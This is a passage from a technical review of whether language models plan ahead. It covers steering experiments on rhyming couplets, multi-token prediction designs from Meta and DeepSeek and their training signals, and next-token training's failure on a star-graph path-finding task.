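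Hanna and Ameisen got a weaker result with open Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for its rhyme sound and amplified those for another. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhyming. To test whether the earlier words in the second line had adapted to the new rhyme, they removed the last word and had the model choose it again, still steering it towards that rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often after the altered line and after the original one, so the altered words didn't seem to lead up to it any better.

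Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion using a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each of ten rhyme sounds, they averaged the hidden states at the end of 85 lines. To steer a model from one rhyme sound to another, they added the difference between the two averages to the hidden state at a single token. When they steered the model towards words like *light*, the line *Soaring above where true joy will sing* became *Soaring above bathed in a golden light*.

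They too removed the last word and let the model choose it again, but they also removed the first line, so the model had only the rest of the second line to go on. Every model still picked a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, and steering shifted this effect to the new rhyme.

The difference between the two tests may explain part of the disagreement. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the model still had the steered rhyme available when it chose the last word, which could hide a small contribution from the words in between. Maar and colleagues' test is more sensitive, but their steering direction may change the topic along with the sound, because lines that end in *light* or *night* probably mention different things from lines that end in *king* or *ring*. For example, a line about lamps makes *light* a likely ending even without a plan to rhyme.

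Their second task partly avoids this problem. They asked questions whose answers were nouns such as *eye* or *heart*, and steered the model from one noun to the other at the question mark. In all 23 models, the choice between *a* and *an* shifted to fit the new noun. This agrees with the result of Hanna and Ameisen's article task, but the effect appears in smaller models.

Ma and Rui examined where models encode information about the rhyme in couplets. The rhyming word comes on average eight tokens after the line break, the distance at which their probes had failed on ordinary text. In couplets, the probes predicted the word from the line break far better. The information was also more concentrated at the line break in the largest model of each family than in the smaller ones.

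They then replaced one token's hidden states in all layers with those from a poem with a different rhyme. The table shows how often the model switched to the other poem's rhyme.

| Model | States replaced at the last word of line one | States replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model relied on the information at the line break. The other models also carried it there, but apparently drew on the earlier rhyming word instead. The Gemma result comes from just five pairs of poems, but control swaps with an unrelated sentence had almost no effect.

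The high numbers for the last word are weak evidence of planning. Replacing the states at *fright* with those from *fear* is much like giving the model a different first line, and any model that can rhyme should respond to that. It could attend to *fear* just before writing the last word, without planning ahead. The line break is more informative because it has no sound to rhyme with. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break also worked in Gemma-2 9B, a much smaller model than Llama-3 70B, so size alone doesn't explain which models use the line break.

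Other research has found information about events much further ahead. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, stopped reasoning models in the middle of maths problems and listed the plausible next tokens. They sampled 128 completions from each token to estimate its chance of leading to the right answer. Linear probes could partly tell the better tokens from the worse ones, and using the probes to pick tokens improved the models' results. But the probes read the hidden state after the model had received the candidate token, so the results don't show that the model had this information when it made its own choice. The models had also been trained further for reasoning, so the results are little evidence about NTP alone.

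### Several tokens from a model trained to predict one

An ordinary language model can also predict later tokens directly, at a cost. Mehra, Alonso Garcia and Mauch (2025), in *On multi-token prediction for efficient LLM inference*, use the rule of total probability. To predict the token after next, they consider each possible next token $y$ and add up the results:

$$p(x_{t+2}\mid x_{\le t})=\sum_{y}p(y\mid x_{\le t})\;p(x_{t+2}\mid x_{\le t},y).$$

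In the earlier example, *Ada is training as* continued with *an* in 60% of cases, and *accountant* followed *an* half the time but never followed *a*. The probability of *accountant* two tokens ahead is therefore $0.6\times0.5+0.4\times0=0.3$, which is also the best possible prediction for Meta's second head.

A perfect next-token model thus already determines what every extra head should predict, so MTP adds no information about which texts are likely. It trains the model to make these predictions in one forward pass, whereas the sum needs an extra run for every plausible $y$.

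Mehra and colleagues tested how much of this answer is easy to extract from the hidden states of Pythia models. They added a one-layer head for the second token and trained it on German–English translation, first with the rest of the network frozen and then with small changes to it. The table shows how often the correct second token was among the five most probable.

| Model size | Sum over next tokens | New head, frozen network | New head, best joint training |
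|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 68.2% | 50.0% | 59.0% |
| 1 billion | 73.0% | 59.0% | 62.3% |
| 1.4 billion | 76.0% | 57.3% | 64.2% |
| 2.8 billion | 77.7% | 60.7% | 66.7% |

The new heads did much worse than the sum, even after joint training. Mehra and colleagues attribute this to the network specialising in next-token prediction. In the larger models, the intermediate layers already come close to the final next-token prediction, and the network has probably discarded information that a second prediction would need. The heads did somewhat better when they could also read earlier layers.

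The comparison isn't entirely even, because the models that computed the sum had been adapted to translation, unlike the frozen networks. One extra layer may also not be enough to work out what follows each possible next token, even if the hidden state contains everything needed.

Two other methods give the network more room to compute. In the Apple paper *Your LLM Knows the Future*, Samragh, Kundu and colleagues (2025) added placeholder tokens to the end of a prompt and looked at what an unmodified model predicted there. In their example, a simple sum, each correct future token was among the 200 most probable. This is a weak result by itself, but a little training made it much stronger. They trained Tulu3-8B, a model based on Llama 3, to fill in eight placeholders. The added weights were active only at the placeholders, so the model's ordinary predictions did not change.

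The model gained an average of 3.17 tokens per step when its own next-token predictions were used to check the extra tokens, with 5.35 for code but only 1.91 for questions about obscure facts. Even the smallest possible set of added weights gave a reasonable speedup. Samragh and colleagues take this as evidence that the original model already contained substantial knowledge of later tokens.

In *Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing*, Goel, Gagrani and colleagues (2026) used no training. They filled the placeholders with the average of the prompt's token embeddings and had frozen Llama 3 and Qwen3 models make predictions there. The program keeps several candidates for each position and accepts one if it matches what the model would have written without the placeholders. This reduced the number of model runs by up to 42%. The state at the placeholder tended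 to resemble the state that the true token would have produced more closely for accepted predictions than for rejected ones. The average similarity was about 0.45 for accepted predictions and 0.35 for rejected ones, where 1 means that the two vectors point the same way.

These experiments show that an NTP model's hidden states contain enough information for further computation to produce several tokens. The tokens may not have been in those states already, because each placeholder passes through every layer of the network, which can compute the prediction along the way. As with other drafting methods, the speedups aren't evidence of planning either.

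### The room left for multi-token prediction

Some internal planning develops without MTP, since most of these results come from models that the researchers describe as trained by NTP. Goel and colleagues say this of Llama 3 and Qwen3, and Maar and colleagues say it of language models in general. Claude 3.5 Haiku may have been trained this way too, but outsiders can't check. Instruction tuning, which trains a pretrained model to follow requests, strengthened the effects that Maar and colleagues measured, but the effects also appeared without it.

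MTP can still add something. In ordinary training, the loss on *accountant* improves the hidden state at *is* only to the extent that the next position uses it. That position has a full set of layers and can attend to *financial records* directly, so it may need little from the state at *is*. Meta's second head has to predict *accountant* from the trunk's states up to *is*, with one layer of its own. This should train the trunk to compute the noun earlier, and the gap that Mehra and colleagues found suggests that ordinary training does not fully do so.

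It is less clear whether this would change the words a model chooses. Large models already use the upcoming noun when they choose the article, and MTP might help smaller ones do the same. MTP has more room to help over longer distances, since most of the models in Ma and Rui's experiment seem to look back at the rhyme only when they need it. NTP can also fail completely on small path-finding tasks in which the right first step depends on the destination.

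However, Meta's and DeepSeek's MTP designs both keep teacher forcing. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own output may create more pressure to plan, because the results of bad planning then affect its training. Larger size and instruction tuning also strengthen planning in ordinary models, so a fair test of MTP has to hold both constant.

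## What do the extra targets change in the training signal?

Multi-token prediction (MTP) gives the error on a later token a second path to earlier hidden states. In the accountant sentence, next-token prediction (NTP) scores *accountant* at the position of *an*, so the error can adjust the hidden state at *is* only through attention. MTP also scores *accountant* at *is*, so the error reaches that hidden state directly.

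### A direct route for later errors

Let $\ell_{i,k}$ be the loss at position $i$ on the token $k$ places ahead, and $\theta_i$ the copy of the weights at position $i$, as in the analysis by Wu and colleagues. For Meta's design with two heads, the gradient for $\theta_i$ is

$$\underbrace{\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_{i,1}}_{\text{next token}}+\underbrace{\sum_{j>i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_{j,1}}_{\text{through attention}}+\underbrace{\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_{i,2}}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{\sum_{j>i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_{j,2}}_{\text{through attention}}.$$

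NTP has only the first two terms. At *is*, the direct term comes from the error on *accountant* and exists even if no later position attends to *is*. Huang and colleagues prove that, on one small task, this more isolated signal lets an early layer learn something it does not learn under NTP.

*The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that each hidden state already has to support both the prediction at its own position and predictions at later positions. Multi-token losses strengthen the training signal about future tokens, but the same vector still has to support both kinds of prediction.

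The direct route also depends on how developers connect the extra heads. *Joint Training of Multi-Token Prediction in Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Coefficient Calibration* (2026) notes that if training stops the heads' gradient before it reaches the main model, MTP has no effect on that model.

In Meta's design, the error on *accountant* passes back through one layer to the trunk's state at *is*. In DeepSeek's design, the error passes back through the module's block and then through the matrix that merges this state with the embedding of *an*. Both the head and the module contain attention, so part of the error also goes to trunk states at earlier positions, such as *records*. The error therefore has a direct route to the state at *is*, but training doesn't force all the information about *accountant* into that state.

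If the extra loss teaches a network to start work early, additional token positions might help it more than they help a next-token model. Gloeckle and colleagues tested this by putting five or ten meaningless "pause" tokens between an arithmetic problem and its answer. Multi-token models did better than next-token models with and without the pauses, but the pauses did not clearly widen or narrow the gap. In a similar test, adding spaces and line breaks to programming prompts raised the average score by 0.14 for a four-token model and lowered it by 0.01 for a next-token model. The researchers call the difference marginal and draw no conclusion about the hypothesis.

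### Extra weight on hard choices

Gloeckle and colleagues give two arguments for why the extra targets should help, in a section they label speculation. One of them counts loss terms. Suppose a text runs *1 2 3 4 5 A B C D*, and every step is easy to predict except the one from *5* to *A*. Once *A* has appeared, *B* and *C* are easy too. Before that, they are as hard to predict as *A*, because they depend on it. With three predictions per position, the hard terms are:

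| Text so far ends in | Targets | Hard targets |
|---|---|---|
| *2* | *3, 4, 5* | 0 |
| *3* | *4, 5, A* | 1 |
| *4* | *5, A, B* | 2 |
| *5* | *A, B, C* | 3 |
| *A* | *B, C, D* | 0 |

The choice of *A* accounts for six loss terms. An easy transition, such as the one from *3* to *4*, accounts for only three, because each token is a target three times. With $n$ predictions per position, the counts are $n(n+1)/2$ and $n$, so a hard choice has $(n+1)/2$ times the weight of an easy transition, whereas in NTP each counts once.

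Gloeckle and colleagues formally define a choice point as a step where the expected reward varies strongly with the token chosen. They believe that the quality of a text depends on getting these steps right. They add that a model trained only to continue text has no explicit reward, so the definition is only an illustration.

The count is weaker evidence about planning than it seems, because only one of the six terms, the next-token loss at *5*, scores the model's choice of *A* as its next token. The other five train the extra heads or predictions at other positions, so they can improve that choice only by changing the trunk.

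The count also measures how strongly neighbouring tokens depend on each other, not how much a choice matters. If a story introduces a character with an arbitrary three-token name, the name gets a weight of six even if the plot doesn't depend on it. A decision that affects only the ending, a hundred tokens later, gets a weight of three, the same as an easy step.

The argument doesn't apply to DeepSeek's design either. With two modules, it also makes three predictions per position, but each module receives the true tokens before its target. *A* is still hard to predict from *3*, *4* and *5*, which gives three hard terms. *B* and *C* are easy for the modules because their input includes *A*. The hard choice therefore has a weight of three, the same as an easy step, unless *B* and *C* are hard for the small modules for other reasons.

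### Mutual information counted twice

The other argument uses information theory. Let $X$ be the next token and $Y$ the one after it, given the text so far. The entropy $H(X)$ measures the uncertainty about $X$, here in bits, and $H(X\mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $Y$ is known. The difference is the mutual information, $I(X;Y)$, which is the same in both directions:

$$H(X)=H(X\mid Y)+I(X;Y),\qquad H(Y)=H(Y\mid X)+I(X;Y).$$

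NTP at this position is concerned with $H(X)$. Two parallel heads are concerned with both tokens, and adding the equations gives

$$H(X)+H(Y)=H(X\mid Y)+2\,I(X;Y)+H(Y\mid X).$$

Gloeckle and colleagues drop the last term because it appears again as the next-token objective at the following position. The mutual information counts twice in the remaining terms, but only once in $H(X)$. Gloeckle and colleagues conclude that MTP makes models more accurate on tokens that matter for the text that follows.

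For example, $X$ could be a fair coin flip, and $Y$ could be either a copy of its result or a separate flip.

| Next two tokens | $H(X\mid Y)$ | $I(X;Y)$ | $H(Y\mid X)$ | NTP: $H(X)$ | Two heads, without $H(Y\mid X)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flip, copied | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Two separate flips | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

By this measure, MTP gives twice as much weight to a flip that the text repeats as to one it never repeats. DeepSeek's module receives $X$ before it predicts $Y$, so the relevant quantity for its design is $H(X)+H(Y\mid X)$, which counts the mutual information only once.

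However, the entropies in that equation are properties of the data, so training can't change them. They determine the lowest loss a model can reach, but don't describe what it learns on the way there. The expected loss on $X$ is $H(X)+D(p_X\,\|\,q_X)$, where $p_X$ is the true distribution, $q_X$ is the model's prediction, and the divergence $D$ measures how far apart they are. Training can reduce only $D$. In both coin examples, the best prediction for each token is 0.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails. A model that already predicts this has nothing left to learn from the loss, however many times the mutual information is counted in it.

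Gloeckle and colleagues recognise that their argument assumes a similar equation for the model's losses, and they derive one in an appendix. It replaces each entropy with a cross-entropy $H(p,q)$, the loss of predictions $q$ on data from $p$:

$$H(p_X,q_X)+H(p_Y,q_Y)=H(p_{X\mid Y},q_{X\mid Y})+2\,I_{p\|q}(X;Y)+H(p_{Y\mid X},q_{Y\mid X}).$$

The "relative mutual information" in the middle is

$$I_{p\|q}(X;Y)=D(p\,\|\,q_X\otimes q_Y)-D(p\,\|\,q),$$

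where $q_X\otimes q_Y$ treats the two tokens as independent and $q$ is the model's joint distribution over both.

Meta's heads predict each token separately and don't supply a joint distribution. If the joint distribution is the product of the two predictions, $q=q_X\otimes q_Y$, then the two divergences cancel, and the relative mutual information, which the factor of two multiplies, is zero.

A joint distribution could instead come from running the next-token head twice. The equation then holds only if this distribution gives the same probabilities for $Y$ as the second head does, which separate heads don't guarantee during training. Even if they agree, capturing the dependence doesn't lower the loss. In the copied-coin example, a model whose joint distribution includes the copying and one that treats the flips as independent both predict 0.5 at each head, so both have a loss of 2 bits.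 The right-hand side of the equation is $0+2\times1+0$ for the first model and $1+2\times0+1$ for the second.

According to the appendix, a small relative mutual information means that the model has exploited the dependence. But in this example, the value is 1 for the model that captures the copying and 0 for the one that ignores it.

These problems don't affect Gloeckle and colleagues' less formal claim that the loss on $Y$ encourages a model to compute features for $Y$ one step early. This could matter in a network that is too small, or has trained too briefly, to fit everything, because the weights of the loss terms then influence which errors it reduces first.

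Gloeckle and colleagues' most direct argument for planning is about word order. Hölderlin's line *Wie konnten auch Worte meiner durstenden Seele genügen?* asks how words could be enough for "my thirsty soul". The final verb, *genügen*, requires the dative case, and the noun *Seele* is feminine. Together they determine the forms of the earlier words *meiner* and *durstenden*, so it would be easier to choose the verb first, then the noun, and then the words before it. If each word is one token, four-token prediction after *Worte* covers all four remaining words, so the loss directly rewards the trunk for representing the verb early. Later layers could then use that representation to choose *meiner*, which would be backward planning. But only the next-token loss rewards using the verb to choose *meiner*, and Gloeckle and colleagues accept that models trained on next-token prediction can learn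 similar mechanisms if they have enough capacity.

### What the extra gradient consists of

*Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* examines the gradient itself, which is more informative about learning than the entropies. It compares an extra head's prediction $p$ of a token with the prediction $q$ that the main model makes for the same token once it has read everything before it. If $x$ is the vector with a 1 for the true token and 0 elsewhere, and $W$ is the output matrix, the gradient at the extra head's final hidden state is

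$$W^\top(p-x)=W^\top(p-q)+W^\top(q-x).$$

Suppose the text is *Ada is training as an accountant*, and Meta's second head gives *accountant* a probability of 0.3 after *as*. One token later, after *an*, the main model gives it 0.5. The head's error on this token is $0.3-1=-0.7$. This is the sum of the head's difference from the main model's later prediction, $0.3-0.5=-0.2$, and the main model's own error, $0.5-1=-0.5$.

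The $p-q$ part trains the head, and the trunk below it, to predict early what the main model will predict with more context. The $q-x$ part, which the paper calls the residual, is mostly noise when the main model is good, because one observed word is weak evidence of how likely each word was.

The paper measured both parts in models of 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters with three DeepSeek-style modules. The residual made up about 80% of the MTP gradient that reached the trunk, and its signal-to-noise ratio was about a quarter of the $p-q$ part's. Moving the trunk's output a small step along $p-q$ lowered the next-token loss, while a small step along the residual raised it. This test used frozen models, and real training updates also depend on the optimisation method.

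Training without the residual gave similar results. The table shows perplexity (the exponential of the average next-token loss, where lower is better) for the largest models.

| Training | Educational web text | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| NTP | 10.57 | 17.50 |
| Standard MTP | 10.89 | 18.16 |
| MTP without the residual | 10.74 | 17.49 |

Standard MTP made next-token prediction worse, and removing the residual reversed part of this decline on web text and all of it on Wikipedia. These models were trained with a weight of 1 on the extra loss, far higher than DeepSeek-V3's, so MTP probably interfered less with next-token prediction in DeepSeek-V3.

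The result also weakens the argument about choice points. At the hard step from *5* to *A*, the main model's prediction is uncertain, so $q$ is far from $x$ and the residual is large. Some of the extra weight on hard tokens therefore adds noise. The useful part of the gradient trains the model to anticipate its own later predictions on text that someone else has written.

### Averages over possible futures

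Parallel heads can combine words that don't belong together, as in *an nurse*. Suppose a sentence continues with *New York* half the time and *Los Angeles* the other half. Each of Meta's first two heads does best by giving both of its possible words a probability of 0.5. If a program draws one word from each head independently, it writes *New Angeles* with probability $0.5\times0.5=0.25$, and *Los York* equally often.

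A head that doesn't receive the middle token has to average over all of that token's possible values. It therefore learns a marginal distribution, meaning the probabilities of one token by itself, and not the joint distribution, which also specifies which tokens go together. *Parallel Token Prediction for Language Models* (2025) shows that this limit remains even with infinite capacity.

This matters for planning because a forecast two tokens ahead can be perfect even if the model hasn't chosen what to write. A hidden state that contains only "*York* or *Angeles*, equally likely" doesn't favor writing *New* over *Los*. The model also doesn't need the forecast to write a city's name correctly, because it can pick *New* at random and then predict *York* from it.

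A state can even leave out relevant information and still give perfect marginal predictions. Ahn, Lamb and Langford (2025), in *Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens*, use a sequence of seven bits whose first four are random. The last three bits repeat the first three if the fourth is 1, and flip each of them if it is 0. After *1 0 1*, the sequence therefore continues with either *1 1 0 1* or *0 0 1 0*. Whatever the first three bits were, each of the next four is 1 half of the time. Parallel heads at the third bit can therefore reach their lowest possible loss by always predicting 0.5, even if the hidden state has lost the first three bits, which are needed to predict the joint distribution.

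*The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves a general version of this. It defines a belief state as a vector that contains enough information to generate the whole rest of a sequence with the right probabilities. For some data, a model can correctly predict the marginal distribution of every future token even though its final hidden state isn't a belief state. The theorem doesn't show that this usually happens in language models. A transformer may also lose little when it does happen, because it can use attention to look up the first three bits later.

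DeepSeek's module receives the true middle token, so it avoids mismatched words. But that token also makes the prediction easier, which may do less to train the trunk to anticipate later tokens. For example, the module can learn that *York* usually follows *New*, regardless of what the trunk computed before *New* appeared.

Ahn and colleagues also object that a module can use its own attention to attend to earlier positions. In the bit sequence, a module that receives the fourth bit needs the first bit to predict the fifth. It can look up the first bit directly, so the trunk's state at the third bit doesn't have to contain it. The trunk still has to supply whatever is too complex for the module's single block to compute, but not information that the module can easily look up.

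### Joint prediction through one hidden state

Ahn and colleagues propose joint multi-token prediction (JTP), which supplies the true middle tokens but closes off the rest of the text. Let $h$ be the trunk's state at *as*. To predict *accountant*, JTP forms two vectors,

$$\gamma h+e(\textit{as})\quad\text{and}\quad\gamma h+e(\textit{an}),$$

where $e$ is a token's embedding and $\gamma$ scales the hidden state. A single attention layer combines them, and the program adds the result to $h$ and uses it to predict *accountant*. The layer has access to this one trunk state and the true tokens after it, but not to any earlier positions. Any information from the earlier text has to pass through $h$.

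The extra layer adds little computation. For $T$ tokens of text, $L$ trunk layers and $D$ extra predictions, the total computation grows as $O(T^2L+TD^2)$. The second term is small compared with the first as long as $D$ is much smaller than $\sqrt{TL}$.

JTP was tested on a path-finding task. The model receives the connections of a graph in which several paths leave one start node, and it must write the path to a given goal. JTP solved graphs with two paths of five nodes, two paths of ten nodes and five paths of five nodes. Meta's heads solved only the smallest graph, and DeepSeek's modules also did poorly, although both designs used more parameters than JTP. DeepSeek's design also predicts the tokens jointly, so JTP's bottleneck of a single hidden state was probably important to its success.

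On ordinary text, JTP made next-token prediction slightly worse. In a model with 162 million parameters, the loss rose from 3.062 to between 3.100 and 3.119, depending on the number of extra tokens. Ahn and colleagues describe the experiment as a sanity check and had not adapted the design to text, so the result doesn't show whether JTP helps a language model to plan.

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, also use a single hidden state and the true next token, but train a small network to predict the next hidden state from them. They prove that if both this prediction and the next-token prediction are perfect, each hidden state is a belief state. Predicting one step ahead is enough because each state must contain the information needed to predict the next state.

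If *New York* and *Los Angeles* are equally likely continuations, a perfect joint prediction links *New* to *York* and *Los* to *Angeles* but gives both cities the same probability. The training objective doesn't reward the model for choosing one in advance.

### What stays short-sighted

The direct training signal at each position covers only a fixed number of upcoming tokens, up to four in Meta's main design and two in DeepSeek-V3. In the couplets that Ma and Rui studied, the rhyming word came on average eight tokens after the line break, so neither design would directly train the line-break position to predict it. Gradients from errors on more distant tokens still reach the line break through attention, as in next-token prediction.

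MTP also keeps teacher forcing, but Gloeckle and colleagues argue that it reduces the resulting mismatch between training and generation. This is partly true of Meta's design. The second head has to predict *accountant* without seeing the true *an*, but everything up to the current position still comes from the real text. Gloeckle and colleagues reject scheduled sampling, which gradually replaces some of the true input with the model's own tokens, because the mixture is often ungrammatical or incoherent.

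The objective also scores the model's predictions against existing text, so it doesn't reward the model for choosing an earlier word because that word makes a good ending possible. Reinforcement learning can supply such a reward. *Joint Training of Multi-Token Prediction in Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Coefficient Calibration* argues that the extra heads should then train on the same reward-based objective as the main model instead of cross-entropy.

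Better forecasts of later tokens would not be enough to show that MTP had made a model less short-sighted. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) trained linear maps on the hidden states of Gemma 2 to predict tokens up to five places further ahead. Features that scored high on its measure of pre-caching contributed less to these predictions than features that helped predict the immediate next token. The paper takes this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs, though the result is a correlation in a model trained with NTP.

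No published study appears to have measured the myopia gap under MTP, where the gap would also be harder to interpret. Myopic training blocks the gradient that flows back through attention but would leave in place the direct loss on *accountant* at *is*. A small gap could therefore mean that the extra heads had already trained the model to prepare, rather than that it did not prepare. A clearer test would be to train one model with NTP and another with MTP, both myopically, and compare their next-token losses. If the MTP model recovered part of the 0.12 that Wu and colleagues' small model lost, the direct loss would be producing some of the preparation that NTP produces through attention.

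## Why does next-token training fail on a simple path-finding task?

The article and rhyme experiments suggest that next-token prediction (NTP) produces some internal planning, but models trained this way can also fail completely on a puzzle that is easy for a person. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed such a puzzle in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* and attributed the failure to teacher forcing. Later work confirmed the failure but disputed the cause.

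### A puzzle with one hard step

In a star graph, several separate paths of equal length leave one start node. The model receives the start node, a goal at the end of one path, and a list of the connections between nodes. It has to write the path from start to goal. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives an example with three paths of four nodes:

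```
4 → 8 → 2 → 7
4 → 9 → 1 → 3
4 → 5 → 10 → 6
```

The model doesn't receive this drawing. Its input lists the connections, called edges, in random order, with the node nearer the start first in each pair:

- **Edges:** 2 7 | 4 5 | 1 3 | 8 2 | 10 6 | 4 9 | 5 10 | 9 1 | 4 8
- **Start and goal:** 4, 7
- **Answer:** 4 8 2 7

The numbers are arbitrary labels that change from graph to graph, so the model has to learn a general method.

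The answer begins with the start node, 4, which the model can copy. The next node is harder because three edges begin with 4 and the right choice depends on the goal. The easiest method is to work backwards from the goal, 7. Only the edge *2 7* ends in 7, so 2 comes before 7. Only *8 2* ends in 2, so 8 comes before 2, and *4 8* connects 8 to the start. After 8, the model doesn't need to look ahead, since only one edge begins with 8 and only one begins with 2.

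A model that picks the first step at random and then follows the edges finds the correct path with probability $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of paths.

### How a shortcut uses up the training signal

With teacher forcing, the model receives the true 8 when it has to predict 2, and the true 2 when it has to predict 7. It can predict both correctly by finding the edge that starts at the node it has just received. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. More training data doesn't remove the shortcut, because the shortcut works on every graph.

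Once the model has learned the shortcut, the loss on 2 and 7 is close to zero, so the model learns nothing more from them. Only the loss on 8 can still train it to look ahead. If one backward lookup goes wrong, the search ends at an arbitrary node, so a model that has learned most of the method predicts 8 no better than one that has learned none of it. If the network could perform ten different operations at each step, a three-step search would have 1,000 possible combinations, only one of which would work. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the learning time grows exponentially with the length of the path, though they describe their case as empirical and conceptual, without a formal proof.

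The lost signal could have helped the model learn to find 8. Predicting 2 without knowing 8 takes a single lookup back from the goal, which is also the first step in the search for 8. Teacher forcing gives the model 8, so it doesn't need this lookup to predict 2.

*The Belief State Transformer* relates the isolated first step to parity, the problem of telling whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Parity is very hard for transformers to learn, and changing any single bit changes the answer.

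In the star graph, the model already fails at the first step. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied that step, a small transformer followed paths of up to 40 nodes almost perfectly. This failure differs from the one NTP is more often criticized for, in which small errors add up. With a 1% chance of error per token, for example, a 200-token answer contains at least one error about 87% of the time.

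### Reversed and hidden answers

They trained three models on 200,000 graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same size. The models were GPT-Mini, a 12-layer transformer trained from scratch; GPT-2 Large, a pretrained 36-layer transformer; and Mamba, a recurrent network that doesn't use attention. The table shows how often GPT-2 Large gave the right answer. Path lengths include the start node.

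| Training | 2 paths of 5 | 2 paths of 20 | 5 paths of 5 | 10 paths of 5 | 20 paths of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random first step, for comparison | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Ordinary NTP | 48.9% | 49.2% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 3.5% |
| NTP on the first step only | 50.2% | 50.4% | 18.9% | 10.4% | 4.5% |
| NTP on reversed answers | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Teacherless training | 99.9% | 0.0% | 99.0% | 97.8% | 0.0% |

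After ordinary training, all three models performed at or below chance. To check for the shortcut, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the models a randomly chosen first step. Except on the 20-path graphs, the models then followed that path to its end at least 96% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

Training on the first step alone, without the rest of the answer, didn't help either, so the first step is hard to learn by itself. The shortcut seems to do harm by keeping the model from using the later nodes to learn that step, rather than by confusing the model.

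With reversed answers, the model writes *7 2 8 4*, where each node after the first is the only one that leads to the node written just before it. The near-perfect scores show that the model can learn each backward lookup, but not that it can chain several lookups in one forward pass, because teacher forcing again supplies every intermediate result.

Teacherless training removes that help. It replaces the answer nodes in the input with identical placeholders, but still asks the model to predict the true nodes. If $r_i$ is the $i$-th answer token and $\$$ the placeholder, the loss is

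$$L=-\sum_i\log p(r_i\mid \text{graph},\text{start},\text{goal},\underbrace{\$,\dots,\$}_{i-1}).$$

The model also generates its answers with placeholders in the input instead of the nodes it has already chosen, so it can no longer follow edges forwards from a revealed node.

On graphs with five paths of five nodes, GPT-2 Large learned the later nodes before the earlier ones, as expected if it worked backward from the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that a model working this way must compute the whole path before it outputs the first step. That would be internal planning, but they inferred it from the order of learning and did not test it by changing hidden states.

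Teacherless training was also unreliable. GPT-Mini solved only the smallest graph this way, and Mamba solved none. Frydenlund counts five successes in 15 experiments, while the published tables, which include one more graph size, show five in 18. In most of the failures, the model could not fit its training data, probably because it had no easy pattern to start from.

### Is teacher forcing to blame?

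Frydenlund (2024) repeated the experiment with smaller transformers, two million graphs and 11 runs per setting, and the results agreed with the original ones. Ordinary NTP and training on the first step alone never succeeded, while reversed answers always worked. Frydenlund also pointed out that the shortcut explains why the model has only the goal to learn from, but not why the goal isn't enough.

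Next-token training fails partly because of how the input presents the graph. Because of the attention mask, the hidden states at an edge can't include information from edges later in the list. To connect *8 2* with *2 7*, the network therefore needs one rule for when *8 2* comes before *2 7* and another for when it comes after. Frydenlund proved that a transformer with this mask can represent a solution, so the difficulty is in learning one.

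Every run succeeded with two to five paths when the list kept each path's edges together and in order and the start and goal came before the graph, but no run succeeded when the edges were shuffled. Success with ordered lists is weak evidence of path-finding, because a model can find the first step by looking back a fixed number of positions from the goal.

Two other kinds of transformer did better on shuffled edges. One reads the whole graph without a mask, then writes the answer with ordinary teacher forcing. It solved graphs with three paths in up to 45% of runs when each training batch also included the same graphs with different goals, so teacher forcing alone is not enough to cause the failure. The other has no mask at all and is trained to fill in hidden answer nodes. With more layers, it succeeded in at least 91% of runs.

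### Too much help, too few easy cases

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, found several ways to teach the task to ordinary language models. The explanation offered there is that the original training gives the model too much information about the answer, which hides the simpler problems inside the task. These changes made the task learnable on small graphs:

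| Change during training | Easier problem that it creates |
|---|---|
| Hide or replace some answer nodes in the input | Find a later node by searching back from the goal |
| Use a random node on the path as the goal | Search back from a nearer goal |
| Mix paths of different lengths | Solve short paths first |
| Train on certain branching trees, test on star graphs | Choose between branches closer to the goal |

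In the example, with 8 hidden, the model has to find 2 by looking back from 7. It then only has to repeat this lookup to find 8. Several of the changes leave the shortcut available for much of the answer, so blocking it isn't essential.

Another experiment suggests, as Frydenlund concludes, that the difficulty lies in reconstructing the paths and not in planning. Before giving the answer, the model had to list the first and last node of every path in the graph. It learned which nodes were first and which were last, but usually could not match them, and only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. Matching them requires following edges but not choosing between paths.

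In both accounts, revealing the answer nodes removes useful training signal. Bachmann and Nagarajan treat this as a weakness of the training objective that probably extends to harder problems, whereas Frydenlund attributes it to an unusually bare task. The successful changes support Frydenlund's view for the star graph, but none of them scaled well to more or longer paths.

The amount of data matters too. Frydenlund's 2025 experiments generated new graphs throughout training and used fewer node labels. When conditions were closer to those of the original experiments, using a random node as the goal worked in only 3 of 20 runs. Teoh and colleagues likewise attribute differences between published results to whether a paper uses the original fixed set of 200,000 graphs or new graphs for every batch, so success rates from different papers are hard to compare.

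### How far ahead can a model learn to search?

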